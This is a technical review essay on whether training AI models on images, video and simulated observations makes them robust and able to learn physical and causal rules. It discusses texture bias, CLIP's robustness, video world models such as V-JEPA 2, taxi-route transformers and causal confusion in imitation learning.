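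Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the conflicting pictures had the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object, and that people answered by clicking on outline icons. They instead removed one kind of clue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the shuffling. The comparison between clues is somewhat uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing left about half the texture and the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

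The two studies disagree about which clue the older network relied on, but both found it more fragile than people. Newer networks are much less fragile. Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods, and it kept 62% of its accuracy after the shuffling. They suggest that training for longer and altering the training pictures in more varied ways helped, neither of which requires a new kind of observation.

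Backgrounds can also mislead a classifier. *Noise or Signal* (2020) showed that classifiers could often name an image's category from its background alone, and that they made mistakes when an object appeared against a background typical of another category. But *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that errors attributed mainly to backgrounds in an existing benchmark were actually caused by unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar categories.

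Image models lost accuracy even on ordinary new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set by closely following the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the drop was probably not due to developers tailoring their models to the old test. The paper suggests that the new images were slightly harder.

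*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change people can barely see could make a network misclassify a picture, and that the same change could cause errors in another network trained on different pictures. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the example of a network that classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a tiny change to the photograph, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

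Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the largely linear way networks add up their inputs. An image consists of many numbers, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. On this account, the network doesn't lack information, since people can still see the panda in the altered image. Progress on this problem has been slower than on texture, and a theoretical paper from 2026 is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

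### CLIP and the source of its robustness

The first large improvement under natural distribution shifts came with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it learned from 400 million web images with their accompanying text. Training takes a batch of these pairs and rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption. For image i, the loss is

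−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors for image i and caption j, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. A second term does the same for each caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points, whereas most ImageNet-trained models lost about 12.

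CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and the use of language was an obvious candidate for the cause. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the phrases used in classification, and the loss. They had to allow for the fact that a model with a better ImageNet score usually does better on shifted data as well. They therefore used a measure called effective robustness:

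ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

β gives the accuracy on the shifted test set expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score as the model being tested. If a model scores 50% on a set of sketches and β gives 30%, its effective robustness is 20 points.

To isolate the effect of captions on robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The two models were equally robust for their level of accuracy, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

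They then switched to about 15 million Flickr photographs chosen without reference to ImageNet's categories. One model learned from the pictures alone, and the researchers afterwards used the captions to find category names for about a tenth of the photographs. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. Both had more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet.

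There was little evidence for the other explanations. Trying over a hundred variations of the phrases used for classification produced no real gain in robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet with several losses similar to CLIP's. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse training images. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use varied web images without labelling them all.

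A wider range of observations did make the models more robust, which is encouraging for people who want to train models on more of the world. But the ImageNet classifiers had also learned from photographs, so observation alone can't explain the gain. Fang and colleagues also compared whole image collections, which differ in more than diversity. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled the mixture of image styles and found that models needed diverse training to handle an unseen style. Even with diverse training, the models sometimes failed on new combinations of style and object.

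*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets, and found that adding data without controlling its quality brought minimal benefit.

### How much was unfamiliar to CLIP

Training on a diverse collection of images may make a model better at handling unfamiliar ones, or it may just mean that more of the images it is tested on resemble its training data. CLIP, for example, did well on sketches, but its training data came from the web, which has many sketches.

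Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first tested this by removing close matches. They took 200 million web images, added ImageNet's training set, and deleted the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have scored about 14%, so close matches seemed to explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

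However, a training set can contain many sketches even if none closely resembles a test sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, found that at least 6.4% of a similarly filtered collection still consisted of renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. The researchers built a classifier to separate renditions from photographs, and trained CLIP models on equally large sets with and without renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the tests.

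| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained only on photographs got less than half as many renditions right as the one trained on a random sample. Both training sets were the same size, so the lack of renditions in the first model's training set must account for most of the difference. The result held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, though we can't be sure it extends to the billions used today.

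For drawings, this overturns the more optimistic reading of the 2023 experiment. The photographs may still have taught something general, because models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The photographs-only model was also as robust as ordinary CLIP on unusual photographs, such as those of objects seen from odd angles, but that may again be because large web collections contain so many kinds of photograph.

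Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that blur, noise and compression are no longer unfamiliar to today's models, because web images are full of them. To test models on something new, they designed six artificial distortions, including rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, breaking it into bent vertical lines and covering it with geometric shapes. They tested 58 image classifiers and ran 11,400 trials with 19 people.

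The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical-line distortion. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on such tests. The models' training data is unlikely to have included these distortions, so the results are strong evidence that image models have become more robust.

Even so, the failures were large. One model that had started from CLIP's training got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, 88.2% of those with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and only 24.6% of those partly covered with stickers. After training on the distortions, it got 67.4% of the sticker pictures right. Evidently, many of these pictures still contained enough information for a correct answer, which the original model had failed to use. The researchers warn that the retrained model may have relied on clues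 that people would consider spurious, so this kind of training isn't a general method for making models robust.

Models and people also often made mistakes on different pictures. The models' agreement with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means their mistakes overlapped no more than chance and 1 means they made identical mistakes. A model can therefore be more accurate than a person overall and still fail on a picture that nearly everyone finds easy.

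### Easy pictures and today's models

The clearest recent evidence of such failures comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026. One of its 544 questions shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on a stricter measure that requires correct answers to four related questions on four tries each.

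People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person on single tries. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat questions or answer the variants, so we don't know how people would do on the stricter measure.

An AI judge estimated that misperceived pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and a second AI judge estimated 72%. Questions with images made up 58% of the test, so a majority is unsurprising. But in a larger set of candidate questions, the models were least accurate on the visual ones and most accurate on mathematics and rule-following, while people showed the reverse order.

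Many of the mistakes were small. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and 16% involved a partly hidden object. Giving a model more time to reason did little to reduce such errors. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This makes sense if the model has already lost or misread the relevant detail before it starts to reason.

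Two other tests support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *StateSight* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles and found that the most common type of error was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture, not faulty reasoning. None of the three tests samples the questions people ask in practice, so none gives an everyday error rate. But they show that training on an enormous number of images has not made models reliable at reading simple ones.

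Still, a model that misreads a picture sometimes has the relevant skill. When one of the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test failed any of the four questions in a family, it failed only one of them 61 to 85% of the time. The models could usually do the task but failed on a particular version of it. Similarly, in the car wash problem, models often have the common sense they need but don't apply it.

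Multimodal training can reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut while introducing another. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious correlations better than simple linear classifiers did, but did significantly worse when a category name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when a picture contained writing. Both weaknesses probably arise because CLIP learned to match images with captions.

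*Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting* (Tsai, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested models after adding noise to their inputs or removing some of them. The tasks included using a pet's photograph, a description and a table of facts to predict how quickly someone will adopt it. A system that first converted everything to text, and had trained on deliberately altered versions of that text, was more robust than Flamingo and Kosmos-2, two older models that take images directly.

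This result suggests that practice with damaged inputs helps a model cope with them. It doesn't show that text is better than images, because the system got its descriptions of the photographs from a vision model, and its special training could take up to ten times as many steps as ordinary training. Without such practice, an image input may give a model one more thing to depend on. LLaVA, for example, became overconfident when it had no picture. Adding an input channel also gives attackers another place to insert hostile inputs.

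### Whether still images are a fair test

Advocates of learning from the world can reply that still images are a limited form of observation. A model that learns from them can't look behind an object, pick it up or wait to see what happens. A child who watches a cat walk from the sofa to the garden sees the same animal from many angles and against several backgrounds, and this variety should stop a learner from confusing the cat with the sofa.

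The failures of image models don't rule out a benefit from training on video or action. People can answer Kelly and colleagues' questions from the same still images, typically in about a minute, so the images must contain enough information. But people learned to see by moving around and handling things, which may be why a still image is enough for them.

These results rule out the broader claim that learning from first-order data is enough to make a model robust. ImageNet classifiers learned shortcuts from over a million photographs, and CLIP needed drawings in its training data to do well on drawings. If video helps, it may be because video is more varied. Repainting photographs also added variety, without any motion, so a fair test of video would need to compare it with still images that are just as varied.

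## Whether watching the world teaches its physical laws

Video shows how things move, so learning physics would help a model predict it. A dropped cup falls in every clip, whatever its colour. A model that had learned the law behind this should also correctly predict events unlike any in its training data, which is the kind of robustness advocates of observation hope for. But a model could instead learn a shortcut that fits its training clips and fails on others.

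### Predicting pixels and predicting descriptions

Most video generators learn to produce the picture itself. They usually work on a compressed version of each clip that retains enough to rebuild the pixels. In the most common method, diffusion, developers add random noise to a clip and train the model to estimate that noise:

loss = ‖actual noise − estimated noise‖²

A trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a clip is left. When developers also supply the first frames, the model's continuation serves as its prediction.

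The joint-embedding approach predicts a description of the missing part instead. In Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, LeCun and others at Meta trained such a model on over a million hours of internet video. Training hides parts of each clip. An encoder E turns the visible parts x into vectors, and a predictor P uses these to estimate the vectors of the hidden parts, whose positions it receives as Δ. A second encoder, Ē, computes the target vectors from the complete clip y:

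loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target vectors for the hidden parts only. It would fall to zero if the model gave every clip the same vector. To prevent this, Ē is computed as a running average of earlier versions of E instead of being trained directly.

LeCun prefers this loss because it lets a model leave out unpredictable details, such as which way his balanced pen will fall. A model that predicts pixels has to predict those details too. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, and a certain pixel will be black (0) in one case and white (1) in the other. The best single guess is grey (0.5), and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long training lasts. A diffusion model avoids the grey by generating one of the two outcomes, but it still has to learn to draw leaves, which a joint-embedding model can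 leave out. However, the joint-embedding loss doesn't specify which details matter, so the encoder may also drop information needed to answer a later question.

### Balls that speed up or turn around

Ordinary video makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a physical law, because a good prediction may just copy a similar clip from the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by simulating simple scenes with coloured balls and training diffusion models only on these. In the simplest scene, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. The model is given three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. Kang and colleagues then compared the ball's speed in the generated clip with the correct speed.

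With 3 million training clips, the 310-million-parameter model had an average error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the training range. This is almost perfect, since the measuring method gave an error of 0.010 even on correct clips. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

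A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training clips, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes turned around mid-clip. The model seemed to be copying the nearest training example, which for some slow balls was moving the other way. Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. When the first frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a square, and it made this kind of swap in all 1,400 test cases.

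The models did much better when the test case fell within the range of the training data. They handled collisions at untrained combinations of speeds if they had trained on both faster and slower ones. They also learned to combine objects in new ways. In a more complex simulation with falling balls, bars and jars, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues tested models on ten combinations left out of training. The share of generated clips that people judged physically implausible fell from 67% for a model trained on 6 combinations to 18% with 30 and 10% with 60. The number of training clips rose along with the number of combinations, so variety may not explain all of the improvement, although adding clips alone had helped little in the first experiment.

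These models were small and trained on very narrow data. A generator trained on all of YouTube would face far fewer cases outside its training data, so it would fail less often, but that wouldn't show that it had learned the physical law.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model could learn Newton's law of gravity from planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data contained only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. The model predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

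The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had been using something like this law to predict orbits, it should have learned the new task easily. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

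That comparison is not entirely fair, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around the sun, even though the force on the heavy one is greater. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so the only clue to a planet's mass was the sun's slight wobble. Jupiter moves our sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), but Vafa and colleagues rounded positions to about 0.014, so the model had little chance of learning the masses. It would have been fairer to ask for each planet's acceleration, which depends only on the sun's mass and the distance. Still, missing information can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which the training data showed at every step.

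Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what such models learn. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Two different positions can have the same legal moves, and telling them apart does little at that point to help a model that only has to predict the next move.

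### A taxi driver who meets a detour

An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained models on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west", again without any prose. One model trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. A second trained on near-shortest routes, which varied as if traffic had changed. A third trained on random walks through the streets.

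All three models were very good at finding a legal route. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. This table shows how many of the routes used only real streets, depending on how often they replaced a turn.

| Training routes | Number of routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
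|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 31 million | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model probably did so well because random walks visit places and make turns that no sensible driver would, so a model can't predict them by memorizing sensible routes. It also had the most data, but that is probably not the reason. The near-shortest model had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, and as many parameters as the random-walk model, yet it did no better than the shortest-route model.

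Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from having the true street map. The map they reconstructed from its routes included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining the same model's internal states. A simple readout of those states could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the states to change the taxi's represented position to one next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then fitted the new position in at least one case, which would not be expected if the model only imitated routes.

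On their account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in its internal states. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can dominate, and the model then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns are stored close together. The signal weakened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation made up 5.4% of the states in one of the tests but 0.1% of those in training. Artificially strengthening the signal removed much of the probability the model gave to illegal turns.

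This is good evidence that observing routes can teach a model the structure of a city. It is also evidence against the idea that a correct world model makes a system reliable, because this model had learned the city's structure and still made illegal turns in situations it had rarely practised.

### Robots and impossible events

The best practical evidence for joint-embedding prediction comes from robots. Assran and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including how the arm moved. To carry out a task, the system considers many possible movements, predicts the vectors that would result from each and picks the one whose result is closest to

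E(picture of the goal).

The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that had learned to imitate recorded movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. There were only 20 trials per task, but the differences are large.

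The team also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, after tuning it on the same kind of robot recordings. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed the pick-and-place tasks. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many options in each round of planning. This supports LeCun's view that a planner shouldn't waste computation drawing every pixel. However, the robot's success depended on the camera's position, because the system has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The system also needed pictures of intermediate goals for the pick-and-place tasks.

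V-JEPA 2 learns things about motion from video that image encoders don't seem to learn from photographs. Simple classifiers attached to its encoder recognized 75.3% of the actions in clips of people handling objects, compared with 50 to 55% for three leading image encoders. The encoders were trained on different data, so some of the gap may have causes other than video.

Recognizing a motion is easier than judging whether it is physically possible. IntPhys 2 tests this judgment with pairs of computer-generated clips. For example, an object stops at a wall in one clip and passes through it in the other. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained linear probes to tell possible from impossible events using V-JEPA 2's internal vectors. The probes were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on VideoMAE2,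 which learns by filling in missing pixels, scored 49.2%.

More powerful probes give higher scores. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that can weigh different moments in a clip, 76.5% for VideoMAE and 60.8% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. The scores are all multiples of 1/51, so the lead over VideoMAE may be a single test item. Shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA 2's score by 23.5 points, which shows that the order of events mattered. But a powerful probe may learn some of the physics itself. These results also give little reason to think that joint-embedding prediction teaches physics much better than pixel prediction does.

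Hristov and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error rises when it is shown impossible events. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so the impossible events were stopping over the hole and falling through the platform. The model's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether on the platform or over the hole. It seems to have predicted that a falling object would keep falling, whatever was underneath. A fixed error threshold for flagging impossible events wrongly flagged 69% of the possible ones, including every sphere that came to rest on the platform.

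The same study tested three models that also take actions into account, including LeWorldModel, a 2026 joint-embedding model. Their errors rose when the researchers gave them the wrong action, as expected of a model that uses actions correctly. But their errors also rose when the researchers changed the colours in a scene, although colour had no effect on what happened.

### Puzzles that are easier to see

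Training on video can also help with problems that have nothing to do with physics. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared CogVideoX1.5-5B, a video generator, with Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. They left both models' original parameters unchanged and trained small add-on modules in the same way. The video model received each grid puzzle and its solution as images, and the language model received them as text.

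On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. In another task, the models had to connect two points on a grid. After 100 training examples, the video model found a valid path 87% of the time and the language model 20.5%. Even with 3,000 examples, the language model reached only 79.5%. The video model also adapted faster when it trained on small mazes and had to solve larger ones, which is a test of distribution shift. It did better on four of five games. The exception was chess, probably because people have written so much about it.

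These results show that training on video helps a model solve spatial problems, but not that it would help a model that receives those problems as text. In a picture, neighbouring squares are next to each other, whereas in a text file a square and the one below it may be many tokens apart. Some of the video model's advantage may therefore come from receiving the puzzles as pictures. With one attempt per puzzle, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 21% of ARC-AGI, compared with 12.5% for the video model, though both were much larger models.

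### How well video generators obey physics in 2026

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated video with real experiments. Researchers filmed 66 set-ups, such as falling dominoes and a ball hitting a rubber duck, from three angles. A model gets the opening of a clip and a written description, and has to generate the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how much movement occurs, and on how closely the pixels match. The researchers filmed everything twice, and a score of 100 means that the generated clip is as close to the first recording as the second one is. In the original tests, how realistic a clip looked had little to do with how accurate its physics was.

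In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that about a third of the descriptions were unclear or wrong, and that some recordings contained irrelevant movement. After correcting these problems, they tested six generators. xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest, at 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 at 33.4 and Wan 2.2 at 32.2. A version of Cosmos 3, Nvidia's 2026 world model, scored 29.1, and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 26.5. The lowest score was 25.3. A model loses points for a plausible outcome that differs from the recording, so a low score does not always mean bad physics.

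Scores depended heavily on how the description was worded. Sora 2 scored 15.7 with the original descriptions and 26.5 with the improved ones, largely because it stopped moving the camera in scenes where the camera was supposed to stay still. With the original wording, Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched a duck that was supposed to sit still. Sora 2 had also scored 40.6 on the original descriptions in October 2025, soon after its release, but only 16.0 that December. So a model trained on an enormous amount of video can still be sensitive to phrasing, one of the failures that learning from observation is supposed to prevent.

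Other tests found specific weaknesses. In an example from *VGI-Bench* (2026), a cup on a laptop's lid stays in place when someone tilts the laptop. *Physion-Eval* (2026) found that generators do well on flames and sunsets but badly on events that can't be undone. For example, an object in a hydraulic press partly recovers its shape, and a dropped plate stays in one piece. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that models handle a single law, such as gravity, better than several in a row, where the result of one is the starting point for the next. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, though the laws are the same.

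A physically correct video can also be misleading. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generator shows an apple falling, it may be applying what it learned about motion or simply following a prompt that mentions a falling apple.

### When a model learns the rule

If a law and a shortcut make the same predictions on all the training data, they have the same loss, and training will tend to find whichever is easier for the network to represent. It therefore matters whether the data contain cases in which the shortcut fails. Random walks contain many turns that a memorized route would get wrong, and the model trained on them learned a map. Clips of fast balls, by contrast, contain no cases in which the rule "balls are fast" fails.

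The data also have to show whatever the law depends on. Orbits hardly reveal a planet's mass, and Kang and colleagues found a similar problem with video. When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, the picture was too coarse to show whether it would fit, so their model generated plausible but wrong clips. Measuring the two widths would help, and stating them in a sentence might too, but more footage at the same resolution would not.

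Internet video is more like the taxi drivers' sensible routes than like random walks, because people film things that are worth watching. They seldom pour water onto a table twenty times from slightly different heights to see where it runs. A million hours of footage will include some of the missing cases, but the results with balls and taxis suggest that adding more ordinary video is an inefficient way to find them. A learner that can choose what to try could look for cases in which its current rule might fail.

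## Observation, intervention and knowledge of causes

A learner that can choose what to try can also find out what causes what, which a learner that only watches often can't do, however long it watches. Judea Pearl arranges questions about causes on a ladder with three rungs. Tiehen's *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* labels them seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing is about which things occur together. If someone opens an umbrella, it is probably raining, so P(rain | umbrella) is higher than P(rain). Doing is about what happens when someone sets a variable. Handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain, so P(rain | do(umbrella)) equals P(rain). Imagining is about how a past event might have gone differently, such as whether a man who got soaked would have stayed dry with an umbrella.

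According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one rung do not in general settle questions on the next. Even a perfect experiment can leave open what would have happened if the past had been different. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover and half die, and the same is true of those who don't take it. These results are equally consistent with the drug doing nothing and with it saving half of the patients and killing the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

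The theorem is about data alone, and knowledge of what influences what can supply the missing information. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) calls an effect identifiable if one can calculate it from observations together with a graph of the causal connections. For example, an analyst who knows and has measured all the confounders can correct for them.

### Shorts and ice cream

Suppose that a man buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, whatever he is wearing. He wears shorts on half of all days. The sun shines on 80% of his shorts days and on 20% of the rest. A model that knows only what he wore and what he bought will learn that

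P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77

P(ice cream | other clothes) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38

Both predictions are correct. But an ice cream seller who concluded from them that free shorts would increase sales would be disappointed. Clothes don't change the weather, and half of all days are sunny, so

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575

and making him wear other clothes gives 0.575 as well. The sun is a confounder, because it affects both his clothes and his shopping. Taking the difference between 0.77 and 0.38 for an effect of shorts is an example of causal confusion, a mistake about which parts of the environment cause which.

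The calculations differ only in how they weight sunny days. Predicting from his clothes requires P(sun | shorts), which is 0.8, while predicting the result of an intervention requires P(sun), which is 0.5. It is easy to use P(sun) for both by mistake, which makes the two calculations give the same answer.

Relying on shorts also leads to bad predictions when conditions change. Suppose the man moves to a place where only one day in ten is sunny, and still wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. Only 31% of the days he wears shorts are now sunny, so P(ice cream | shorts) falls from 0.77 to 0.45. Adding data from the new place doesn't help a model that can't tell the two places apart. If it were trained on equal numbers of days from each, it would learn a probability of 0.66, which is wrong in both places.

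Some AI safety researchers therefore doubt that training on ever larger fixed datasets can eliminate causal confusion. One reasonable objection is that a large network can infer a missing variable from other clues. If the records also mention sunglasses and sunscreen, for instance, the network may work out the weather. The objection is especially reasonable for text, which is full of such clues. But the network can't always check its guess without a label or an experiment.

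A camera that records the sky solves the problem, because the model can then learn that the chance of a purchase is 0.9 in sun and 0.25 otherwise, and that clothes make no difference once the weather is known. These probabilities also hold in the cloudier place. This is a good argument for direct observation, because the camera captures the confounder, weather, which was missing from the record of clothes and purchases.

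A confounder that the camera can't record would bring the confusion back. Suppose, changing the numbers slightly, that the man buys ice cream on all his sunny days off and 70% of his sunny workdays. If three quarters of his sunny days in shorts are days off, but only a quarter of his other sunny days are, the camera will record purchases on 92.5% of sunny days with shorts and 77.5% of those without, so shorts will again seem to matter. A picture of the sky can't correct this, though a diary entry showing whether he was off work might. Whether observation helps therefore depends on whether it captures the missing variable.

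### When seeing more makes driving worse

Extra observations can even make a system less reliable. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary self-driving car. A network learns to drive from camera footage and a record of a human driver's actions. The footage shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is already braking usually continues for a moment. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light won't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were hidden from the camera, the network would have to learn to watch for the pedestrian instead.

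The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong. In the games, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. Networks that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those that couldn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when it played, so choosing between the networks by their predictions on recordings would have favored the worse player.

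They also point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of the networks also received the car's recent path. This table compares them; lower perplexity means the network predicted the recorded driving better.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
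| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with less information drove almost twice as far. The collision counts varied a lot, and Wang and colleagues did not test why the recent path hurt performance, but causal confusion would produce this pattern.

De Haan and colleagues largely fixed the simulated tasks with a little trial and error. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then let it play with various subsets hidden and gradually favoured those that scored well. In the two tasks without images, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. In Pong, they first compressed each frame into 30 numbers. That allows 2³⁰, or about a billion, subsets, so they assumed for simplicity that each number contributes separately to the score. The method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number printed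 on the screen.

This is good evidence that acting can expose a shortcut that recordings don't reveal. But the method relied on inputs that were already separated into meaningful parts. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one task together, the method performed worse. They also tested it only in fairly simple settings.

Causal confusion is still a problem for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot controllers that base their movements on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Vision-language-action models often respond little to changes in an instruction's wording. One proposed explanation is that the dense visual input overrides the few words of the instruction. If so, more visual data of the same kind could make the problem worse.

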